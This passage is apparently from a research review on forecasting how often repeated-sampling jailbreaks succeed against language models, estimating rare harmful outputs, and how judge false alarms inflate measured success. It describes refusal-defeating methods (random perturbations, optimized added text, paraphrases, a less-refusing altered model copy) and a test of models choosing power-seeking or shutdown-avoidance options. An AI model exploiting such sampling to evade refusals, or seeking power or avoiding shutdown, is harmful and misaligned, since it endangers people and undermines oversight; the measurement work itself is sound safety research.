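If the curve has a known shape, a tester can measure its early part and estimate the rest. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the success rate at 10,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points across models and types of request, and tended to be too low where the success rate was high.

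A rough version of this calculation needs only the published success rates. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extending the straight line through the values at N = 100 and N = 1,000 predicts 79% at N = 10,000, compared with a measured 78%. The same calculation comes within two percentage points of the measured rate for all six models in the table of written requests. The early values come from reshuffled attempts, so they include information from later attempts and the calculation isn't a true forecast.

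Feng and colleagues tried to forecast ASR@1,000 from much less data, using 100 draws per request. The obvious method, which substitutes each request's observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, fails for requests with low success rates, which matter most to the forecast. A request with a true p of 0.5% has no successes in 100 draws about 61% of the time. Its estimated p is then zero, which implies that it will never succeed, although it has a 99% chance of succeeding within 1,000 draws.

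Their alternative fits α and β to the numbers of successes and failures for all the requests together. Requests with no successes then count as evidence about the shape of the spread near zero, and no single request needs an exact rate. The forecast starts from the measured success rate at n draws and extends the power law from there:

forecast ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

Across 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges, the average forecast error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 individual errors average 1.66.) The largest error was 6 points, on GPT-4.1 mini with random perturbations, where the forecast was 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%.

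Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exactly right at 100%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the tendency to forecast too low and leave its cause for future work. The Beta assumption passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. It failed or came close to failing in the other three, where the distribution of rates seemed to have two peaks, with too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded.

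The number of requests limits these forecasts as much as the number of draws. Cutting the test set from 159 requests to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. More draws on the same requests can estimate each rate more precisely, but the tester still has only a few dozen requests from which to estimate how the rates are distributed, and only a handful of those requests are hard. Feng and colleagues stress that α and β describe one test set under one attack method and one judge, so a forecast for one combination doesn't apply to another. They didn't test the most expensive models, such as GPT-5.2.

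### An exponent that drifts

An upward bend from a power law would explain why forecasts come out too low. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the curve bends this way because the exponent rises slowly with N.

His model borrows from the physics of particles that escape over an energy barrier. Each draw must get over two barriers before the model produces a harmful answer, and the chance of success is

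p = e^(−A − h/T)

A is a barrier fixed for each request, h is a second barrier whose height is drawn at random for each perturbation, and T is the sampling temperature. For example, one draw in ten succeeds when A = 2.3 and h = 0. If a perturbation adds h = 2.3 at T = 1, the chance falls to one in a hundred. Within a request, h follows an exponential distribution, so low barriers are more common than high ones. Five numbers per model describe how the two barriers vary across requests.

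ASR@N depends on each request's effective barrier E, which is −log of its per-draw success rate. Biroli finds that E is roughly normally distributed across requests, so the per-draw rates are roughly log-normal. On Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from 2024, E had a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. The median request had a per-draw rate of about 1.2%, and a request two standard deviations harder had a rate of about 0.04%.

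After N draws, the requests still unanswered are mostly those with p below 1/N, or equivalently E above log N. As log N moves further into the tail of E's bell curve, the share of requests beyond it falls at an ever faster rate. Far into the tail, the exponent is approximately (log N − m) ÷ s², where m is the mean of E and s its standard deviation. This exponent keeps rising as N grows, whereas a Beta distribution over p gives a constant exponent.

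Biroli measured the local exponent (the slope of the curve at one value of N) on Qwen2.5 7B, with 10,000 draws for each of 400 requests. Granite Guardian, a general harm classifier, and HarmBench's own classifier scored the answers.

| N | Measured, Granite Guardian | Measured, HarmBench classifier | Predicted for the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
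| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The exponent increases with each row in both measured columns. In contrast, Hughes and colleagues' power law, fitted to the first 100 draws, gives a slope between 0.13 and 0.28 over the whole range.

The six models from 2024 don't show the same drift. The exponent, measured on −log ASR, is higher between N = 1,000 and N = 10,000 than between N = 100 and N = 1,000 on two of them and lower on four. This is only weak evidence against a drift, because the reshuffling probably inflated the rates at N = 1,000 and made the later growth look slower than it was.

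Biroli then fitted each formula to results from the first 100 perturbations per request and used it to predict the unanswered share at up to 10,000. The table gives the factor by which each forecast typically missed, so 1.0 would be perfect and 2.0 means the forecast was typically double or half the true share. The factors are converted from his average errors, which he reports on a logarithmic scale.

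| Model and judge | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, Granite Guardian | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench classifier | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, both judges must agree | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Granite Guardian | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench classifier | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, both judges must agree | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

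The log-normal model was best in every row, which supports the shape of the curve. But "the first 100 perturbations" contain 30,000 answers per request, because Biroli collected 300 answers to each perturbed prompt. That is more than the 10,000 draws he then forecasts, and far more than the 100 draws that Feng and colleagues worked from. The result therefore doesn't show that a tester with 100 answers per request could forecast a hundredfold increase this accurately.

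Predictions across temperatures also support the barrier picture. In the formula, temperature acts only on h, the barrier that changes with the perturbation. Using data from temperature 1, Biroli predicted success rates at four other temperatures. The errors were between an eighth and a quarter as large as those from a version of the formula in which temperature acts on both barriers.

He also trained a simple linear predictor to estimate h from the model's internal state after it had processed the perturbed prompt but before it had written anything. On Qwen2.5 3B, the predictor explained 69% of the variation in h on requests it hadn't seen. Hughes and colleagues had found no common feature in the text or audio of successful perturbations, so these results suggest that what makes a perturbation succeed is easier to find inside the model than in the prompt. On Gemma 2 9B, the predictor explained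 only 19%.

### Does the curve turn exponential?

If the lowest per-draw rate in a test set is clearly above zero, the unanswered share must eventually fall exponentially instead of following a power law. In the four-request example above, the average unanswered share is 32% after 1,000 draws, 9% after 10,000 and 0.001% after 100,000. The last drop is steep because only one request still has a meaningful chance of going unanswered after 10,000 draws, and that chance shrinks exponentially.

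Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report such a change when an attacker adds specially constructed text to a request. Without the added text, their success rates grew as a power law. With it, the success rate on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, rose much faster than a power law would allow, while that of a stronger OpenAI model still followed one. They describe both cases with one formula:

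1 − ASR@N ≈ c × N^(−ν) × (1 − q)^N

Here q is the lower limit of the per-draw success rates across requests, ν describes how many requests have rates near that limit, and c is a constant. If q is zero, the last factor is 1 and the formula is the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues, with ν in place of b. If q is above zero, the last factor eventually dominates. On Llama 3.2 3B, the added text raised q to about 10%, so even the hardest requests have at most about a 0.5% chance of remaining unanswered after 50 draws.

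To explain why added text might have this effect, Halder and colleagues built a theoretical model from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms pull on one another in conflicting directions. The model's outputs are strings of two symbols that fall into clusters, one of which counts as unsafe. They represent the attack as a magnetic field that pulls outputs toward the unsafe cluster. In this model, growth follows a power law when the field is weak and is exponential when it is strong, so a single mechanism can produce both. The evidence that real language models work this way is that the theoretical curves qualitatively resemble the measured ones.

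Biroli thinks the exponential part may come from the size of the test set. Any finite set of requests has a hardest one, and once the others have succeeded, the curve depends only on that request. On Qwen2.5 3B, with Granite Guardian as the judge, the hardest of the 400 requests succeeded in about 0.9% of 10,000 draws, and the curve broke away from the log-normal prediction at around 110 draws. Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its hardest request began to determine the result, which happened later for larger subsets. If the exponential growth came from a minimum rate shared by all requests, the break should stay at about the same N regardless of the number of requests.

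The two studies contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest because they concern different settings. Halder and colleagues add text optimized to defeat the refusal and sample answers to the resulting prompt. Biroli draws a new random perturbation each time and says that his framework doesn't cover the optimized attacks Halder and colleagues used. An optimized addition could plausibly raise every request's success rate well above zero, which would make the exponential growth real at any test-set size. Random perturbations leave some requests with very low success rates, so the size of the test set is the more likely explanation there. Running the subset test on optimized prompts would show whether the break moves.

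A judge that wrongly flags a small share of refusals as harmful also sets an artificial minimum on every request's apparent per-draw success rate. Biroli read answers and found that nearly all the successes Granite Guardian recorded on the 20 hardest requests were false alarms, so we can learn little about truly harmful answers from the break at 110 draws.

### The limits of extrapolation

The evidence for a drifting exponent comes from a narrow set of experiments. Biroli used only open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested forecasts up to 10,000 draws on two of them, both Qwen models. Most of his perturbations added random noise to the numbers that represent words inside the network, which someone who can only send text to a model can't do. His five-number description also fitted the results of random changes to the request's characters, the kind Hughes and colleagues used, but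 he tried those on only one model and didn't extend that test to 10,000 draws.

His main dataset was a single collection of 400 harmful requests. As a check, he ran Qwen2.5 3B on 200 HarmBench requests, forecasting from 50 perturbations to about 2,000. With Granite Guardian as the judge, the log-normal forecast of the share of requests still unanswered was off by a factor of 1.3, the Beta forecast by 1.5 and the power law by 6. With either stricter scoring method, all three were within about 10% of the actual share. Between 86 and 135 of the 200 requests never succeeded in those runs, so the curves had barely begun to diverge.

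When Biroli fitted the log-normal model to half of the 400 requests and forecast the other half, it usually did better than the Beta model. It did badly on Qwen2.5 3B with Granite Guardian, missing by a factor of about 3, compared with about 4 for the Beta model. With only 200 requests in each half, the one or two hardest control the end of the curve, and a fit to other requests cannot predict how hard those will be.

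How far the curve can be extended also depends on whether some requests can never succeed. The Beta and log-normal models both give every request a success rate above zero, so ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which a fraction of requests has a rate of exactly zero, so the curve levels off below 100% by that fraction. The data often can't distinguish between the two cases, since even a request with a per-draw rate of one in a million has a 99% chance of no success in 10,000 draws. On Qwen2.5 7B, 43 of the 400 requests had no success in 10,000 draws that both judges accepted. The log-normal model assumes these requests would eventually succeed, but the measurements are equally consistent with some of them never succeeding.

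## Can a rare behavior be forecast before anyone has seen it?

A model in public use can produce a rare failure without an attacker, because every answer is another draw. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per answer is more likely than not to appear within a million answers, and after three million the chance is 95%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

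Pre-release tests are far too small to measure rates this low. A developer who tries 1,000 prompts once each and sees no failures can hardly distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

The risk may also be concentrated in a few prompts. An average failure rate of one in a million could mean that one prompt in 10,000 fails 1% of the time and the rest never fail. A test set of 1,000 prompts would then have about a 90% chance of containing none that can fail. Jones and colleagues try to solve this by measuring how close each test prompt comes to failing, then using the worst ones to forecast the risk in a much larger set.

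### Three ways to measure the risk

Jones and colleagues define three risks for a model that will receive n queries.

| Risk | Definition |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among the n queries |
| Behavior frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold |
| Aggregate risk | The chance that at least one answer shows the behavior, if the model answers each query once |

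Worst-query risk, behavior frequency and aggregate risk can differ greatly for the same model. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, and the behavior frequency is zero for any threshold above that. The aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful answer, is over 99.99% because ten harmful answers are expected.

### A line through the ten worst prompts

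The forecast has five steps.

1. Collect m test queries of the kind the model will receive in use, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. In a set of 1,000, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, two in 1,000 reach the second highest, and so on. Fit a straight line to the logs of these shares: log(share above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
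4. To forecast the worst of n queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b) ÷ a. (The paper prints this with the sign of b reversed.)
5. Convert the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Because of the double logarithm, every value of ψ corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, whereas a straight line through the probabilities themselves would eventually pass 100%.

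Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If ψ follows a straight line, −log p falls by another third each time n grows tenfold.

| Queries (n) | −log p | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
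| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The first two rows are measurements and the other three are forecasts. They follow the same power-law form that Hughes and colleagues fitted to ASR@N, but here it describes the worst query instead of the share of requests that succeed.

The same line gives the other two risks. In the example, it reaches 1.7% at n = 100,000, so the behavior frequency for a threshold of 1.7% is one query in 100,000. For the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing n elicitation probabilities at random. They take most of them from the measured values and use the line for the few that are too extreme to appear in the test set.

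### Why the tail might be straight

Extreme value theory is the statistics of the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Its central theorem is about the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum settles into a stable shape as the number of draws grows, that shape must belong to one of three families, Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull.

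The straight line comes from the Gumbel family. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the share of values above x is

1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ) ÷ β)

For large x, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The log of the share is then approximately −(x − μ) ÷ β, a straight line in x.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three families applies. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with the training of language models, where the log of the prediction error falls roughly linearly with the log of the amount of training. Trying more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimization, so the worst score might grow similarly. They offer this as intuition and leave testing the fit of each family to later work.

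A Gumbel limit doesn't guarantee a straight line over a long range. The maximum of many draws from a normal distribution also tends toward a Gumbel shape, but the log of a normal distribution's tail keeps bending downward, so a line fitted to one stretch overestimates the tail further out. The simpler method that Jones and colleagues use for comparison assumes this kind of tail, because it fits a normal distribution to all the scores, which makes −log p log-normal. The ten-point line is fitted only to the extreme queries.

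### How far off the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries as a test set and forecast the worst-query risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

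Sampling enough answers to measure so many small probabilities would have taken too much computation, so the researchers mostly calculated the probability that a model would write one particular sentence containing the harmful information. This can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. For behavior frequency, they used the probability of a single key word in that sentence.

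The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Risk | Ten-point line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, so these forecasts are rough. The worst-query forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

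The ten-point line's average error on worst-query risk fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal fit barely improved. The log-normal forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates the more dangerous mistake because they give a developer false confidence.

The behavior-frequency test comes closest to forecasting something nobody has seen, because it covered only behaviors too rare to expect in the test set. In that test, the log-normal fit's error grew with more data, from 3.3 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 4.0 with 1,000. Averaging the line's forecasts over many random test sets halved its error, so much of the error in a single forecast comes from which ten queries happen to rank highest.

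The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, since a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted the share that contained the key word. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no later query would be worse than the worst test query. These errors aren't comparable with those for the fixed sentence, because this experiment could only measure probabilities large enough to show up in a few hundred answers.

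### Choosing power, and choosing a tester

In a second set of experiments, which involved no attempt at misuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Jones and colleagues then gave the model being tested two-option questions, where one option meant seeking power, avoiding a shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model would choose that option under a given system prompt.

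The line's average error on worst-query risk was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test set had pushed the probability of the bad option above 50%, the errors rose to 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the log-normal fit. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options might not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

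They also used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write test queries on a fixed budget. The stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote better queries, but the weaker one could write many more for the same money. Forecasts from a small sample of each model's queries identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated, which would happen if the true tail bends downward.

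### What a forecast has to assume

The forecast assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. A developer can approximate the real distribution with past traffic or a small trial release, but people find new uses for a model, and attackers change their queries in response to its answers. Jones and colleagues didn't test any such shift.

The experiments also fell well short of real deployment scale. The longest worst-query forecast covered 90,000 queries. Aggregate forecasts went up to 500,000, but the simulated deployments reused the same 100,000 queries, so nothing rarer than one query in 100,000 could appear. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, because on a logarithmic scale that means extending the same line only a little further. But going from 1,000 test queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and the experiments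 covered less than three.

An alternative is to search for the worst prompt directly by optimizing it. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in use, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. They also suggest that, after release, a developer could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic as a warning signal and update the forecast as new queries arrive.

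### Estimating a probability without waiting for the event

The forecast requires the elicitation probability of each test query, and small probabilities are slow to measure by sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024) formulated the general problem, which they call low probability estimation, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a random input would lead a model to output one particular token. The model always picked its most likely token, so all the randomness came from the input.

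The experiments used tiny models of one, two and four layers, so that the true probabilities could be found by brute force, with about 4.3 billion runs. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce the target token even once on average.

Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution chosen to make the event common, then corrects for the change. If a draw x produces the event, it counts as p(x) ÷ q(x) successes, where p(x) is its probability under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one. The average over many draws approaches the true probability, as long as q can produce everything that p can.

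Importance sampling still has to find at least some inputs that trigger the event, but Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't. One version splits each of the model's internal states into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them, which turns 65,536 observed states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This version was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton think such methods are still worth developing because triggering inputs can be too hard to find. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, for example, nobody could find an input that gives a particular output, but that output's probability would be easy to estimate.

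Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Some estimates were exactly zero, which broke the scoring formula, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages, since a one-in-a-million event can consist of six successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. When their scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. A safety audit might therefore prefer recombination even though it is less accurate.

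### An unsafe copy of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to the answers of full-sized chat models. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests in their original wording.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model picks its likeliest tokens | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws |
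|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Hughes and colleagues stopped at 500 unperturbed attempts, so these results show what plain repetition can achieve beyond that point, at least on small open models.

Angell and colleagues avoided taking 10,000 samples for every request by changing each model's internal activations to make it refuse less often, sampling from this altered copy and correcting for the difference. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 draws and the altered copy gives it half the time. Each such answer from the copy then counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002 successes. In 500 draws, the copy gives the answer about 250 times, for a total of 0.05 successes. Dividing by 500 gives the correct estimate of one in 10,000. With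 500 draws from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of never seeing the answer.

The correction works badly if the altered copy rarely produces some of the harmful answers that the original can give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how such answers lead to huge weights and unstable estimates. Suppose the original in the example also gives a second harmful answer once in 10,000 draws, but the altered copy gives it only once in 100,000. In 99.5% of runs of 500 draws, the second answer never appears and the estimate is half the true value, with no sign that anything is missing. In the remaining runs, it appears with a weight of 10 and the estimate is about 100 times too high.

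Angell and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the altered copy close to the original. They blended the two models' token probabilities and switched back to the original model partway through an answer. They chose the blend that worked best on a tenth of the requests, then used it for all of them.

The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 took only 500 samples. The reduction in samples was similar for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), and it was largest where the behavior was rarest.

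However, the comparison can't check the smallest estimates. At a true rate of one in 10,000, the 10,000 plain samples contain one success on average and often none, and the researchers left out requests with no successes. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of five in a trillion on Phi-4, which nobody could confirm by sampling.

### The same question in other words

Estimates that take less compute also made it possible to measure how much the wording of a request matters. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the refusal. The elicitation probability often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For the Phi-4 request estimated at five in a trillion, it rose to 0.15% in the most harmful paraphrase.

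They checked the effect on 100 requests, drawing 100 plain samples of each with the original wording and 100 with the paraphrase that had the highest estimate.

| Model | Harmful answer within 100 draws, original wording | Harmful answer within 100 draws, worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

Ordinary users word the same question in many ways, so a low probability of eliciting a behavior with one wording is weak evidence that the behavior will be rare across the traffic a model receives.

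Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases as a test set to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%. If F is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. The predictions were close to the measured values. The task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the new set was only about twice as large as the test set and the random split probably put paraphrases of the same request in both.

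### How reliable are the shortcuts?

Liu and colleagues compared Angell and colleagues' method with one of their own, which samples only from the original model but pauses generation at several points. At each pause, it groups the partial answers, makes extra copies of those in uncommon groups and drops some of those in common ones. It reweights the answers so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, though poor groupings make it noisier.

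With 1,024 samples on Llama 3.1 8B, Angell and colleagues' method had errors of 31%, 44% and 129% relative to the reference rate on three kinds of harmful request, while the rival method had errors of 14%, 16% and 26%. But the true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, which is high enough to estimate by plain sampling. Averaging five plain runs of the same size would give typical errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. The altered model was also meant to make harmful answers more common, but on one kind of request it gave them in only 2.3% of its samples, compared with 2.6% for the original, so the comparison probably didn't test it in a good configuration.

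A better test of rarity used a small model that writes children's stories. After one opening, the model produced toxic text about once in 80,000 draws. The best versions of Liu and colleagues' method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same accuracy. Angell and colleagues report a much larger gain, a factor of 10 to 20, but with different models and tasks.

Both methods need access to the model's internals, so only the developers can use them on models such as Claude or GPT. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

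Liu and colleagues' method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. In another test with the story model, they broadened the definition of toxic text after drawing the samples. Estimates from the altered model's samples were off by 58%, because that model rarely produced the newly included kinds of text. Most versions of Liu and colleagues' method, which sampled from the original model, were off by 1% to 2%.

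## How much of the measured success is the evaluator's error?

All the success rates in the previous sections depend on a judge, which can flag harmless answers as harmful (false alarms) or pass harmful answers as harmless (misses). If a tester draws one answer per request, a 1% false-alarm rate adds at most one percentage point to the success rate. With repeated sampling, the tester keeps any answer the judge flags, so every extra draw is another chance for a false alarm to count as a success.

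### One flag in eleven

Let p be the chance that a draw is truly harmful, and f the chance that the judge wrongly flags a harmless draw. If the judge catches every harmful answer, it flags about p + f of all draws. The share of flags that are real is then about

p ÷ (p + f)

Suppose a model answers a request harmfully 0.1% of the time, and the judge flags every harmful answer but also 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 samples, the model gives about 10 harmful answers and the judge wrongly flags about 100 harmless ones, so only about one flag in eleven is correct. After 500 samples, the chance of at least one flag is 99.6%, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is only 39%.

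Even a model that never gives a harmful answer can appear to fail, because the judge may flag a refusal as harmful. The table gives the chance that this happens at least once in N refusals.

| False-alarm rate per draw | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

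To keep the chance of at least one false alarm in N = 10,000 refusals below 1%, the judge would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million. To confirm a rate that low by hand, someone would have to check about three million refusals and find no wrong flags.

False alarms distort the measured success rate most on hard requests. Suppose the judge wrongly flags f = 1% of responses. If a request's true success rate per sample is p = 10%, about 91% of flags are real, but if p = 0.001%, only one flag in 1,001 is. These errors also make forecasts less reliable, because the hardest requests determine how the success rate grows at large N.

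Misses distort the measured success rate less than false alarms do. A judge that randomly misses 70% of harmful answers lowers the per-draw success rate from p to 0.3p, which has about the same effect as making 30% as many draws. This shifts the success curve to the right, but the successes it counts are still real. False alarms count harmless answers as successes, and more draws produce more of them.

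### Stopping at the first flag

Hughes and colleagues stopped sampling a request at its first flag and threw out false alarms afterward, so a false alarm used up that request's only chance. In the example, the first flag is false ten times out of eleven. The chance that the request counts as a success after N draws is

[p ÷ (p + f)] × [1 − (1 − p − f)^N]

The measured success rate levels off at 9%, while the true chance of a harmful answer keeps rising and passes 99.9% by N = 10,000. The same effect appears in the published results for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, whose curves flattened at large N because reviewers had reclassified some flags as false alarms. Hughes and colleagues say this flattening wrongly suggests a limit to the attack. They recommend using a better classifier and continuing to sample after a false alarm.

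GPT-4o often wrongly flagged answers as harmful when they restated the request, were too short to be useful, or tried to decipher the garbled text instead of complying. To prevent these false alarms, the program ignored answers of 50 words or fewer and answers that differed from the request by no more than eight words. The reviewers read only flagged answers, so the experiment can't show how many harmful answers GPT-4o or these filters missed.

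*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic judges, recommends collecting several flagged answers per request. In its example, a single flag has a 9% chance of being real, and the chance that at least one is real rises to 61% with ten flags and 85% with twenty.

The paper also corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. In the example, this turns 99.6% into 9%, a fair estimate of how often a single kept answer is harmful. It is far below the 39% chance that at least one of the 500 draws was harmful, because the judge flags five or six answers on average and the correction counts only one.

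### What people found when they read the answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested five attack methods, including best-of-N, on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests. An automatic judge selected the answers that looked harmful, and people then rated more than 6,000 of them from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), counting 3 or above as harmful. The paper compared these ratings with the verdicts of four other widely used judges. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

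The test was harder than ordinary grading because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, which make up most of a model's answers and are easy to classify. A judge could match human judgments on 99% of all answers and still do badly on this set. But the borderline answers matter most for best-of-N, since they decide whether a request counts as a success. The researchers found that best-of-N was especially prone to inflated success rates because it gives the judge so many answers to misclassify.

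Biroli ran a smaller audit that also covered unflagged answers. In one run, he drew 10,000 answers per request from Qwen2.5 3B, four million in all, and scored them with Granite Guardian and HarmBench's classifier. He labeled 500 of them blind by hand, 100 from each of five groups. He counted an answer as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even partially or in degraded form. The percentages leave out 37 answers he marked as unsure.

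| Verdict of the two judges | Answers in the group | Harmful on reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged it | 5,092 | 88% |
| Only HarmBench's classifier flagged it | 6,118 | 73% |
| Only Granite Guardian flagged it, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2% |
| Only Granite Guardian flagged it, other requests | 166,159 | 12% |
| Neither flagged it | 3,819,738 | 3% |

After weighting by group size, 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of the HarmBench classifier's were correct. But Granite Guardian caught 85% of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, while the HarmBench classifier caught 30%.

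The last row implies that about 3% of the 3.8 million answers that neither judge flagged, or 119,000, were harmful. That is four times as many harmful answers as in the other groups combined. The estimate rests on only three harmful answers among the 96 that Biroli could label, and his confidence interval runs from 1% to 9%. But even 1% would be more than all the real successes the judges found. Both judges probably missed most of the harmful answers, although many of those may have been partial or degraded.

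Assuming the same false-alarm rate for every request wouldn't correct Granite Guardian's results. When Biroli made that assumption, the best estimate of the rate was 0.3%. But on the 20 hardest requests, Granite Guardian flagged about 1.4% of answers, nearly all of them wrongly. A judge's average false-alarm rate can therefore understate its errors on the requests that matter most at large N.

### Same answers, different success rates

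Biroli fitted his barrier model three times to another set of 12 million answers from the same small model, changing only which answers counted as harmful. A request's barrier is −log of its per-draw success rate. The average barrier rose from 3.07 with Granite Guardian to 6.53 with the HarmBench classifier and 7.56 when both had to agree. At these barriers, a typical request succeeds about once in 22 draws, once in 690 and once in 1,900.

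In the run with 10,000 draws per request, all 400 requests succeeded at least once according to Granite Guardian. Five never succeeded according to the HarmBench classifier, and 39 never did when both judges had to agree. ASR@10,000 was therefore 100% with Granite Guardian, 99% with the HarmBench classifier and 90% when both had to agree.

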